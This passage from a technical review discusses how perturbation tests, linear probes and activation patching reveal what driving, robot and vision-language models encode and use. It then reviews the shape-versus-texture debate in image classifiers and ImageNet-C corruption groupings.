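Suppose the model gets 60% of the pairs right with intact images, 56% with the background patch and 35% with the patch over the vehicle. The estimate of reliance is then 21 percentage points rather than the full drop of 25, because the background patch alone lowers the score by 4. If the difference between the two patches has a standard deviation of 30 points across the 40 scenarios, its standard error is 30 ÷ √40 = 4.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 30. An interval from −3 to +4 would mean that the vehicle hardly matters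 for the task, while one as wide as −20 to +25 would mean that the experiment needs more scenarios.

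## Do these tests reveal what a model represents or only what it uses?

Suppose a driving model plans the same path whether or not a parked car is in the image. The model may not have encoded the car, in which case it needs better vision. Or it may have encoded the car in its internal vectors but not used that information to plan the path, in which case better vision won't help. A perturbation test can't distinguish these explanations because it only compares outputs. The dependency measure *D* used by He and colleagues has the same limit, yet they also draw conclusions about the model's internals, for instance that planning may rely on "a compact set of high-level semantic features". Testing such a claim requires examining the model's internal vectors.

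### Probes and matched scenes

The usual tool is a linear probe, which takes the vector *h* from one layer of the frozen model and computes

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *σ* converts any number into a probability. The experimenter trains only *w* and *b*, for example to predict whether there is an obstacle in the lane, then tests the probe on new images.

Matched counterfactual scenes are pairs that differ only in the property of interest, so the probe cannot use other clues, such as sunny weather in all the pictures with obstacles. Comparing the model's plans for the two scenes is also a perturbation test.

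A probe gives a lower bound on what the vector contains. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, use the inequality

*I*(*h*; *Y*) ≥ *H*(*Y*) − probe's average loss on new examples

where *Y* is the property, *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about it and *I*(*h*; *Y*) is the information *h* carries about it. If half of the scenes contain an obstacle, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that *h* contains at least 0.9 bits. A probe with a loss of 1 bit shows only that *h* contains at least zero, which is always true. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the property is missing. The model may have encoded it in a nonlinear form or in other tokens.

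A successful probe can mislead because it may have memorized its training examples. To check for this, researchers also train it on a control task with random labels, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes for words. If the probe does equally well on the control task, its accuracy is little evidence about the model. Even a sound probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. Researchers can test this by removing the probe's direction from the vectors and seeing whether the output changes, but the probe may give weight to features that have little effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model's truth probe. Features chosen with their activity taken into account flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as the features that best matched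 the probe's weights.

### Counting squares

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that causality and decodability can each occur without the other. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, which it did without error. They then used *activation patching*, which copies an internal vector from a run on one image into a run on another and lets the computation continue.

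In one example, one picture shows a square and a rectangle, and another shows only the same square. When Huang and Chang copied the square's token from the two-object run into the one-object run in the middle layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2. The token must have carried something about the total, although probes read the count from such tokens poorly. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the tokens had no effect.

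Part of this mismatch has simple explanations. The network computes its answer from a separate summary token, so object tokens in the last layer can no longer affect the output. The probes were also trained on only about 750 examples, each a vector of 768 numbers, and more data might have improved their accuracy in the middle layers. The summary token shows the mismatch more clearly. Probes read the count from it with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

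Using a probe and an intervention together can also show that a model answers without relying on a representation. Some VLMs generate extra internal tokens before answering and are trained to make these tokens resemble the relevant part of the image. Zhang, Fang and Liang tested five versions of such a model and found that zeroing these tokens, adding noise to them or replacing them with another question's tokens changed accuracy on a visual search benchmark by at most about four percentage points. In the standard version, a probe predicted the answer with 32.5% accuracy from these tokens and 69.1% from the model's state just before the answer.

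### Availability and authority in Alpamayo-1.5

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (October 2026) apply this approach to driving. They study Alpamayo-1.5, which, like its relative Alpamayo R1, outputs a written explanation and a path. It generates the path by *flow matching*, which turns random noise into a path in small steps.

They consider three reasons why the model might plan a path into an obstacle. The obstacle may be missing from the visual representation, so that it lacks *availability*. The path generator may be unable to produce a safe response. Or the obstacle may be available but lack *authority* over the plan:

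authority = distance between *q*(obstacle present, *e*) and *q*(obstacle absent, *e*)

where *q* is the distribution of paths the model generates and *e* is the same ego history in both cases. Perturbation tests measure something close to authority. In practice, Cercola and colleagues use simpler measures, such as how far the planned path goes. They call authority insufficient if the plan changes little compared with its response to an input known to matter and still runs into the obstacle.

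#### The matched scenes

The main scenes were built at six sites in the CARLA driving simulator. A stationary obstacle stood 8 to 30 m ahead in 144 of them, and the other 24 were empty. Alpamayo-1.5 generated six paths for each scene. The car's path overlapped the obstacle in 58.1% of the samples, and in 65.0% at six new sites.

Yet a linear probe separated obstacle scenes from empty ones with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random obstacle scene a higher score than a random empty one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m away still led to an overlap. At 8 m, most paths slowed nearly to a stop, but too late.

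To test whether the generator could brake in time, Cercola and colleagues added a penalty for driving past a safe stopping point. At each step of flow matching, they nudged the path to lower the penalty. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position and size, the overlap rate fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the original sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new ones. The remaining overlaps at the original sites all occurred at 8 m, where a car or truck leaves too little room to stop. By this estimate, braking alone could not have prevented about a quarter of the overlaps at those sites.

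The result makes it unlikely that the model fails because it cannot brake, though strong enough guidance could presumably force almost any generator to stop. The model also brakes without guidance, which is better evidence. In 24 closed-loop test scenes, a vehicle ahead stopped and the car had to brake to avoid it. The unguided model slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which the other vehicle drove on, but still hit it in 13 scenes. With guidance, it hit none. The stopped vehicle therefore affected the unguided model's plan, but often too little to prevent a collision.

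#### What the plan depends on

Cercola and colleagues also removed one input at a time on 120 real driving clips. Without ego history, the planned path shifted forwards or backwards about ten times as much as it did with blank cameras. On another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks, it shifted about 12 times as much. The gap mostly disappeared for sideways shifts, so the cameras matter relatively more for steering than for speed.

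The factor of ten is a rough guide, because removing the ego history may also disrupt a model that was trained with it. And where nothing requires braking, blanking the cameras removes little information about speed. The same problem affects another of their results. In 273 real situations with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with the car's speed and 0.009 with the distance to the object, but most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which a good driver wouldn't have braked for either.

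The written explanation had even less influence on the planned path than the cameras did. When Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead from lengthwise to sideways, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path became 0.41 m longer. They treat this only as supporting evidence because rotating the vehicle also changes the image.

#### What the probe detected

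An AUC of 0.998 for the presence of an obstacle doesn't show that the model encodes the obstacle's distance, which a planner also needs. Cercola and colleagues therefore replaced the exact geometry in the guidance with estimates from the model's own visual tokens. Estimates based on overall statistics of the tokens reduced the overlap rate at the new sites from 65.0% to 28.6%. A small attention-based readout that kept the spatial arrangement reduced it to 11.7%, close to the 6.0% achieved with exact geometry. The tokens evidently contain most of the necessary information about distance as well.

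However, the probe trained on CARLA scenes failed in a second simulator, which is built from real recordings. After retraining, it could tell vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. The high AUC may mean that the model encodes whether something is in the lane, but braking also requires it to encode whether that thing is moving. Cercola and colleagues say that their probes show only that information is available in the model.

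They also tested Senna, a model that outputs driving decisions in words. Its decision was to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without the hazard, even though it often described the stopped vehicle.

### Unused or overridden?

Information may also influence the output but be outweighed by something else. This is easier to show with robots than with cars because an experimenter can change the instruction without changing the scene.

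*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four robot models by asking each to pick up a different object from the one it had learned to pick up in that scene. In 86.5% to 98.3% of simulated trials, the robot went for the old object. Linear probes, applied to two of the models, identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. But the probes used vectors from the tokens of the instruction, which names the object. Their accuracy therefore shows that the models retained the name, but the models may still have failed to find the object in the picture.

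Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by swapping the requested object with another and recording where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs almost always went to where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts, under a strict criterion that excludes lucky hits.

In π0.5, the instruction can reach the action by two pathways. Image tokens can read the instruction, and the action tokens then read the image tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this the grounding pathway because it connects the object's name to its place in the picture. The action tokens can also read the instruction directly. They blocked each pathway separately:

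| Pathway blocked | Moved object reached (of 200) |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 |
| Direct pathway | 64 |

They conclude that π0.5 uses its visual input, but that the instruction, acting through the direct pathway, often sends the arm back to the familiar place. The rise from 29 to 64 is stronger evidence than the fall to zero, because general damage to the model could also cause the fall but is unlikely to improve the model's aim.

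When the objects were in their usual places, π0.5 reached them in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct pathway blocked. A test on only familiar scenes would therefore have suggested that this pathway hardly matters. Both pathways lead to the same place in those scenes, and they conflict only when the object is moved.

The researchers then strengthened the effect of the grounding pathway and removed the effect of the direct pathway while the model generated its actions. On a benchmark with relocated objects, this raised the share of attempts that reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%. Another method, which strengthens the effect of the whole instruction, sometimes reduced the number of successful reaches. For a can of alphabet soup, the number fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, because the method also strengthened the model's tendency to reach for the soup's old location.

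An older model, π0, also returned to the familiar place, but neither block made it reach the moved object. Its attention from the object's name didn't follow the object either. The two models make the same mistake, apparently for different reasons, and their outputs alone would not have revealed this.

### Signs of image-free answering

Models can answer many benchmark questions without the image, so they might also answer from the text when an image is present. *Mirage Probes* (June 2026), by Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, looks for internal signs of this.

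Nobody can directly observe whether a model ignored an image, so the researchers used a proxy label. They called an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and non-mirage-like if the model, without it, responded that it couldn't answer or expressed uncertainty because the image was missing. The mirage-like label can be wrong, because a model may use an X-ray and still arrive at the answer it would have guessed without it.

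To keep the probes from relying on topic, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. When one phrasing led to a mirage-like answer and another to a non-mirage-like one, they paired the two, so each pair had the same image and nearly the same question. They also trained a simple classifier on the text of the answers to measure how well wording alone distinguishes the two kinds of answer. Random guessing gets 50%.

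| Model | Question set | Linear probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probes did best on the radiology questions. Elsewhere, they beat the text classifier by only one to three points in some cases, on test sets of at most 100 examples, so those differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers used all the examples instead of matched pairs, the text classifier often beat the linear probe.

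Probes on the difference between a model's internal states with and without the image did much better, reaching 97.4% for Ovis on the matched radiology pairs. But the label depends on what the model does without the image, so these probes may do well partly because of how the label is defined.

The researchers found no signal in the vision encoder. This is unsurprising, because a typical encoder processes the image without the question. Both members of a matched pair would therefore produce nearly the same visual tokens, and no probe on those tokens could tell them apart.

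They suggest two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text and ignores the image, and another in which it behaves as if it had seen a picture that isn't there. To support this, they measured how the log-probability of the right answer changes when the prompt includes the question instead of just asking for the answer. For Ovis, including the question raised it by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro but lowered it by 0.41 on VQA-RAD, so the radiology questions alone gave the model little help. They present the distinction as a hypothesis and call their evidence correlational.

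### Following the damage through the layers

Researchers can also measure how a perturbation changes the internal vectors at each layer. *The Shape of Noise*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does this for image corruptions. It identifies which layers amplify a disturbance and which suppress it, and finds that the pattern depends on the architecture. It also injects disturbances directly into intermediate layers and uses the resulting profiles to make the networks more stable. Such a profile can distinguish two networks with the same overall error.

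A large shift in a layer doesn't mean that the layer causes the error. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compared three measures in five language models given questions with typos: how much each layer's vectors changed, how much activation patching there affected the result, and how well a small trained correction there repaired the error. The measures pointed to different layers and in some important cases were negatively correlated.

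A small shift is ambiguous too, because training can make an encoder insensitive to a particular kind of damage. In *Probing Perturbation Invariance in DINOv2*, also at ICML 2026, Labaz and Rumezhak added blur or noise to AI-generated pictures and real photographs and measured how far the encoder's patch tokens moved. With a mild blur used in DINOv2's training, the shifts for the two groups differed little (an effect size of at most 0.134). The effect size was 0.93 with strong noise, which was absent from training, and at least 1.47 with stronger blur than in training.

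### What each level needs beside it

At the *channel level*, removing the image also removes everything a probe could look for, so the probe has to run on intact images, with matched scenes to measure authority. If the probe detects an obstacle, but neither adding the obstacle nor removing the image changes the plan, the model has encoded the obstacle without acting on it. Activation patching can then help locate the relevant stage. *Where Hallucinations Live* (2026) runs VLMs on noisy or swapped images and restores the clean internal vectors one layer and one group of tokens at a time. The noise strength has to be set for each model, because the typical size of visual vectors varied more than tenfold between models.

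An *information-level* test needs the same probe at every strength of damage. If the score falls but the probe still detects the property, the detail survived and the problem lies later in the model. If the probe fails but the score holds, the task probably doesn't need that detail. The experimenter should also retrain the probe on damaged images, since a probe trained on clean ones may fail only because the vectors differ from those in its training data. For Impromptu-VLA, a probe for the other vehicle could test whether heavy downsampling removed the information needed to detect it, which might explain why a blurred image was worse than none. Even when information survives, a model may not use it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that, on tasks such as matching parts of objects between pictures, VLMs often failed to use visual information present inside their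 language models.

At the *structure level*, the layout may still be readable after the shuffle because visual tokens can encode it in their contents. A probe should therefore try to read an object's original position from the shuffled tokens. Exchanging tokens between images, as Cui, Prakash and colleagues did, then tests whether the model uses that information. They found that the encoder stores both an object's absolute position and its place in the order of objects, so a probe for only one of these could miss the other. The prompt should also stay fixed. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), asking for step-by-step reasoning in text suppressed one route by which spatial information reached the answer, while a prompt that directed the model to the image preserved it.

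## Can perturbations be grouped by shape, texture and colour instead?

Researchers who study image classifiers often group perturbations by whether they remove an object's shape, texture (surface patterns such as fur or brickwork) or colour. This grouping is older than the three levels of channel, information and structure. It grew out of a dispute over whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) recognize objects by shape or by texture.

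### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried to remove texture completely by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. People recognized these much better than CNNs did. But the networks had learned from photographs, so they may have done worse only because such pictures were unfamiliar.

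The researchers therefore made pictures that keep more of the look of a photograph but contain contradictory evidence. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce for example a cat with elephant skin. The set has 1,280 pictures from 16 categories of object. An answer counts if it names the category of either the shape or the texture:

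shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Ten human observers had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1% and classified the cat as an Indian elephant. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a random painting, so texture no longer predicts the class. The shape bias rose to 81%. They concluded that the preference for texture comes from the training data, not the architecture.

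Cue-conflict tests are still in use. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that encoders trained with language guidance rely more on shape, as measured on a cue-conflict set of small images.

### Three objections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the experiment:

- The textures are impure. They carry colour and pieces of outline as well as surface pattern. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies side by side, so a "bottle texture" is full of small bottles.
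- The texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture's category than for the shape's.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the 16 objects, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The test also leaves out colour, and it is hard to apply to images such as X-rays.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add evidence that many of the pictures are hard to interpret. They asked people to name either the shape or the texture and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people can't identify the texture, their shape answers are weak evidence of which cue they prefer.

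CNNs also did poorly when they could choose among all of ImageNet's classes instead of the 16 categories. They named the shape correctly on 4% of the pictures and the texture on 21%, so their first choice matched neither on about three quarters. The shape bias does not reflect these failures because it counts only the answers that match the shape or the texture. It is 80% for a network that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right, and also for one that gets 8% and 2% right.

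### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue from an ordinary photograph and measuring how much accuracy falls. They use two operations for each cue:

- *Shape:* patch shuffling, or patch rotation, which turns each piece of the grid without moving it elsewhere.
- *Texture:* Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, or a bilateral filter, which mainly averages neighbours of similar colour and so keeps strong edges sharper.
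- *Colour:* greyscale conversion, or channel shuffling, which exchanges the red, green and blue values.

Four metrics, computed by comparing the altered picture with the original, test whether an operation removes its target and spares the rest. The proxies for texture are the variance of brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. The proxies for shape are the similarity of the edge maps and the correlation of the brightness gradients. A value of 1 means no measured loss. The table gives the average of each pair of metrics over 800 ImageNet photographs.

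| Operation | Texture kept | Shape kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 × 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 × 6 grid | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The metrics help in choosing among similar operations. For example, Burgert and colleagues rejected box blur because it destroys nearly two thirds of the measured shape, even though it removes the most texture.

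These metrics are less reliable as proof that an operation is clean. The texture metrics have a ceiling of 1, so they can't measure the extra fine detail that patch shuffling creates at the borders between pieces. The shape metrics compare the original and altered pictures position by position. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a whole picture five pixels sideways lowers these metrics sharply, although every object keeps its shape. All four metrics use greyscale versions of the pictures, so they can't measure how much colour an operation removes.

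### Humans and networks compared

Burgert and colleagues showed 20 people 800 photographs from 16 categories, each for 200 milliseconds. Each person saw a given photograph in only one of five versions. People chose from an alphabetical grid of words, with an extra button for "not clear", to avoid the problem with the icons. The networks classified the same pictures, and an answer counted only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%.

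The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the intact ones. The two ResNet50 networks have the same architecture but different training. The "modern" one was trained for much longer and with heavier *augmentation* (altering images during training).

| Viewer | Global shape (3 × 3 shuffle) | Local shape (6 × 6 shuffle) | Texture (bilateral filter) | Colour (greyscale) |
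|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet50, standard | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet50, modern | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| DeiT | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 |
| CLIP ViT | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

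The standard ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced the texture, but only 28% when the 6 × 6 shuffle broke up the shape and left the texture inside each piece intact. A network that recognized objects by fine texture alone should have done well on the shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. The network relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebra, corn and stone wall.

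Part of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is over the definition of texture. They define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can contain small shapes, as in the picture of many bottles. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so some of what they call local shape is texture by the older definition.

Training clearly matters, because the modern recipe raised ResNet50's figure for local shape from 0.276 to 0.618. CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with text, comes closest to the human figures, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that this supervision encourages more human-like vision. But DeiT reached 0.730 on local shape without training on text. The 50% rule also lowers the figures of networks that make less confident predictions. When the most probable category counted as the answer, ConvNeXtV2's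 figure rose from 0.647 to 0.748, close to the human figure of 0.763.

#### Grid edges

Patch shuffling creates a grid of artificial edges, which alone could confuse a network. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide borders from the shuffled image onto the intact one.

| Network | Grid | Borders only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 4 × 4 | 0.809 | 0.548 |
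| ResNet50, standard | 8 × 8 | 0.540 | 0.069 |
| ResNet50, modern | 4 × 4 | 0.870 | 0.837 |
| ResNet50, modern | 8 × 8 | 0.554 | 0.344 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 × 4 | 0.957 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 0.911 | 0.347 |

Shuffling always did more harm than the pasted borders, so the edges it creates don't fully explain the results, though they may explain a good deal. In the modern ResNet50, the loss from the borders was 80% as large as that from the 4 × 4 shuffle and 68% as large as that from the 8 × 8 shuffle. In ConvNeXtV2, it was only 14% as large at 8 × 8. These percentages overstate the effect of the edges because the borders also interrupt real contours a little.

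The modern ResNet50's advantage on shuffled pictures must come mostly from something other than tolerance of edges. Modern training recipes often erase rectangles or paste pieces of one picture into another, which might accustom a network to such edges. But in the control with 8 × 8 borders, the modern ResNet50 did hardly better than the standard one (0.554 against 0.540), while its result on shuffled pictures was five times as high.

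#### Unequal strengths

The comparison between cues has a more serious weakness. By Burgert and colleagues' own metrics, the bilateral filter leaves 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves 18% of the shape. A larger fall in accuracy after shuffling could just mean that shuffling is the stronger operation.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues try to correct for this. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features, without a neural network, and measure how well these features separate the 16 categories:

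*J* = scatter between categories ÷ scatter within categories

degradation = 1 − *J*(altered pictures) ÷ *J*(intact pictures)

If *J* falls from 4 to 3, the degradation is 0.25. They suppress texture with Gaussian blur. To suppress shape, they replace patch shuffling with a smooth distortion that warps the picture without cutting it. At equal degradation, all five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

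The matching may not be the main reason for the reversal, much of which seems to come from using different operations. At the example settings that Jiang, Luo and colleagues report before any matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The scale is also questionable because they fitted the feature space to the same 800 intact pictures that serve as its reference, which probably exaggerates how separable the intact categories are.

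We therefore can't yet say whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture, because the answer depends on which reasonable operation and scale one chooses. Comparing networks under the same operation is safer. The standard and modern ResNet50 received identical shuffled pictures, so the difference between 0.276 and 0.618 doesn't depend on how one equates shuffling with blur.

### Natural, medical and aerial images

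Suppression doesn't require style transfer, so Burgert and colleagues could also apply it to medical and aerial images. They used ResNet50 throughout, with five datasets from each field. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and accuracy on intact images is 1.

Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those for medical images depended more on colour, which matters in stained tissue and skin lesions. Results varied between datasets, however, and one set of chest X-rays had no colour. Networks for aerial images were most affected by texture suppression. This is plausible because a field or a residential area has a typical surface pattern but no typical outline.

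Pretraining also affected how much networks relied on each cue. Networks for aerial images that were pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less performance under texture or colour suppression than those trained from scratch, but up to 7% more under shape suppression. Reliance on a cue therefore depends on the network, its training and its task.

### Why preference and reliance can differ

A cue-conflict picture tests which cue a network follows when two cues disagree, while suppression tests how well the network performs without one of them. The two tests can give different results even in a very simple network.

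Suppose a network adds up evidence from texture and shape. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the texture contributes 3 units for "cat" and the shape contributes 2, while no wrong class gets more than 1, even if one cue is removed. If the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 units and "cat" gets 2, so the network always follows texture and has a shape bias of zero. But "cat" still wins if one removes either the texture or the shape from the ordinary photograph, because the remaining cue contributes at least 2 units. The network therefore has a complete preference for texture, but by the suppression test it relies on neither cue.

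*The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a case in which the two measures disagree. A network that had acquired a shape bias from training on Stylized-ImageNet lost accuracy under patch shuffling and patch rotation in much the same way as an ordinary network. The training had changed which cue the network favoured when shape and texture conflicted, but apparently not how much it depended on continuous outlines.

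*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods by perturbing cue-conflict images. Most of the VLMs it tested, which dated from 2023 and early 2024, had a shape bias between 53% and 74% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. Random noise hides surface patterns but leaves large outlines visible, while patch shuffling breaks up the outlines and preserves the surface patterns.

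| Model | Shape bias, undamaged | Highest with noise | Lowest with patch shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 89.5% | 8.4% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 91.7% | 6.1% |

Up to a certain strength of damage, the models got better at naming the surviving cue as they got worse at naming the damaged one. They were switching cues, so a moderate shape bias did not mean they couldn't use texture. The result also supports the operations, since each mainly weakened the cue it was meant to weaken. With stronger damage, accuracy on the surviving cue fell as well.

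A VLM's preference for shape or texture also depends on the prompt. Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. The visual tokens must therefore contain usable information about both cues, and the language model helps determine which cue the answer is based on. A cue-conflict score for a VLM describes the model with a particular prompt.

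### How the cues map onto the three levels

The two groupings overlap, but neither is a finer version of the other.

| Operation | Cue it suppresses | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling, patch rotation | Shape | Structure, although He and colleagues rearrange only tokens |
| Blur, bilateral filter | Texture | Information |
| Greyscale, channel shuffling | Colour | Channel by the formal definition, but unlike either channel operator |
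| Noise replacement, image removal | All three | Channel |
| Token pruning | None in particular | Information |
| Token shuffling | None directly | Structure |

Patch shuffling is a structure test, but what it disrupts depends on patch size. If the patches are larger than the cars in a street scene, shuffling mostly moves whole cars. If they are smaller, it also cuts the cars apart. Both disturb the layout of the scene, but only the smaller patches test the shape of objects. Token shuffling separates layout from shape further, because the encoder has already processed each car intact. Grouping perturbations by shape, texture and colour leaves no separate category for layout, which matters little for naming a single object but a great deal for driving.

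Blur is an information test, but some information tests suppress more than texture. The heaviest downsampling that He and colleagues applied, which harmed Impromptu-VLA most, leaves little of a vehicle's outline, so it suppresses both shape and texture. Burgert and colleagues' metrics could show how much shape and texture remained at each of the three downsampling strengths, and whether the large performance losses began where the outlines disappeared.

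Greyscale conversion fits the formal definition of the channel level, but none of the eight operators isolates colour. The tests might therefore miss a driving model's inability to tell a red light from a green one by colour. A greyscale condition would be easy to add, though a model could still identify the signal from the position of the lit lamp.

Burgert and colleagues' cue-based operations all change pixels before the encoder, so they can't show at which stage a model loses or ignores information. They also don't include a test without an image. An image classifier hardly needs one because the image is its only input. But if a driving model kept its score when shape, texture and colour were each removed in turn, it might be switching between cues, or it might be relying on its ego state instead of the camera. Only removing the whole image could distinguish these explanations.

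## How are groupings of corruptions used in robustness research?

Robustness researchers grouped corruptions years before He and colleagues proposed their three levels. A grouping can help researchers choose varied test conditions, explain why a model fails under only some conditions, or decide what to add to the training data. A grouping that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another.

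### Families by apparent cause

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test for image classifiers. The test applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions are grouped roughly by the source of the damage into four families: noise, blur, weather and "digital" changes such as compression. The families are mainly meant to ensure variety. The paper also provides one extra corruption per family for tuning, so that researchers don't have to tune models on the test itself.

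Some corruptions are harder than others, so they measure every model against AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of foggy photographs at the five severities, and a newer network misclassifies 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The sums are 350 and 265, so the newer network's corruption error for fog is 265 ÷ 350 = 76%. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. For ResNet-50 it is 76.7%:

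| Family | Corruption errors of ResNet-50 (%) | Family average |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 80, shot 82, impulse 83 | 81.7 |
| Blur | Defocus 75, frosted glass 89, motion 78, zoom 80 | 80.5 |
| Weather | Snow 78, frost 75, fog 66, brightness 57 | 69.0 |
| Digital | Contrast 71, elastic distortion 85, pixelation 77, JPEG 77 | 77.5 |

The 57% for brightness means that ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet more there than on other corruptions, not that brightness changes are easy. The family averages differ by at most 13 points, but snow and brightness, both in the weather family, differ by 21, so a family average is a poor guide to the scores of its members.

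The average over all 15 corruptions can hide a severe failure on one of them. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4%. It makes between 97% and 109% as many errors as AlexNet on 14 of the corruptions, but a third more on JPEG compression. Equal weights are also arbitrary, because darkness is far more common than snow for a camera in a tunnel.

A network can also lower its mCE by being more accurate in general. In the fog example, suppose the error rates on clean photographs are 44% for AlexNet and 24% for the newer network. Over the five severities, fog then adds 350 − 5 × 44 = 130 points to AlexNet's errors and 265 − 5 × 24 = 145 points to the newer network's. The *relative* corruption error is the ratio of these increases, 145 ÷ 130, or 112%. The newer network therefore loses more accuracy to fog, although it still makes fewer errors in it. ResNet-50 shows the same pattern, with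 a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness in itself barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

How corruptions are grouped is partly a convention. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) sort 27 distortions by how they look. They put pixelation under "spatial" and contrast under "luminance", while ImageNet-C has both under "digital". They use the categories to test whether VLMs can name the type and severity of the damage in a picture, since a VLM that can't recognize damage is less able to warn users about it. The best of 18 models chose the right one of four answers 61.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the majority vote of three people.

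### Groups by spatial frequency

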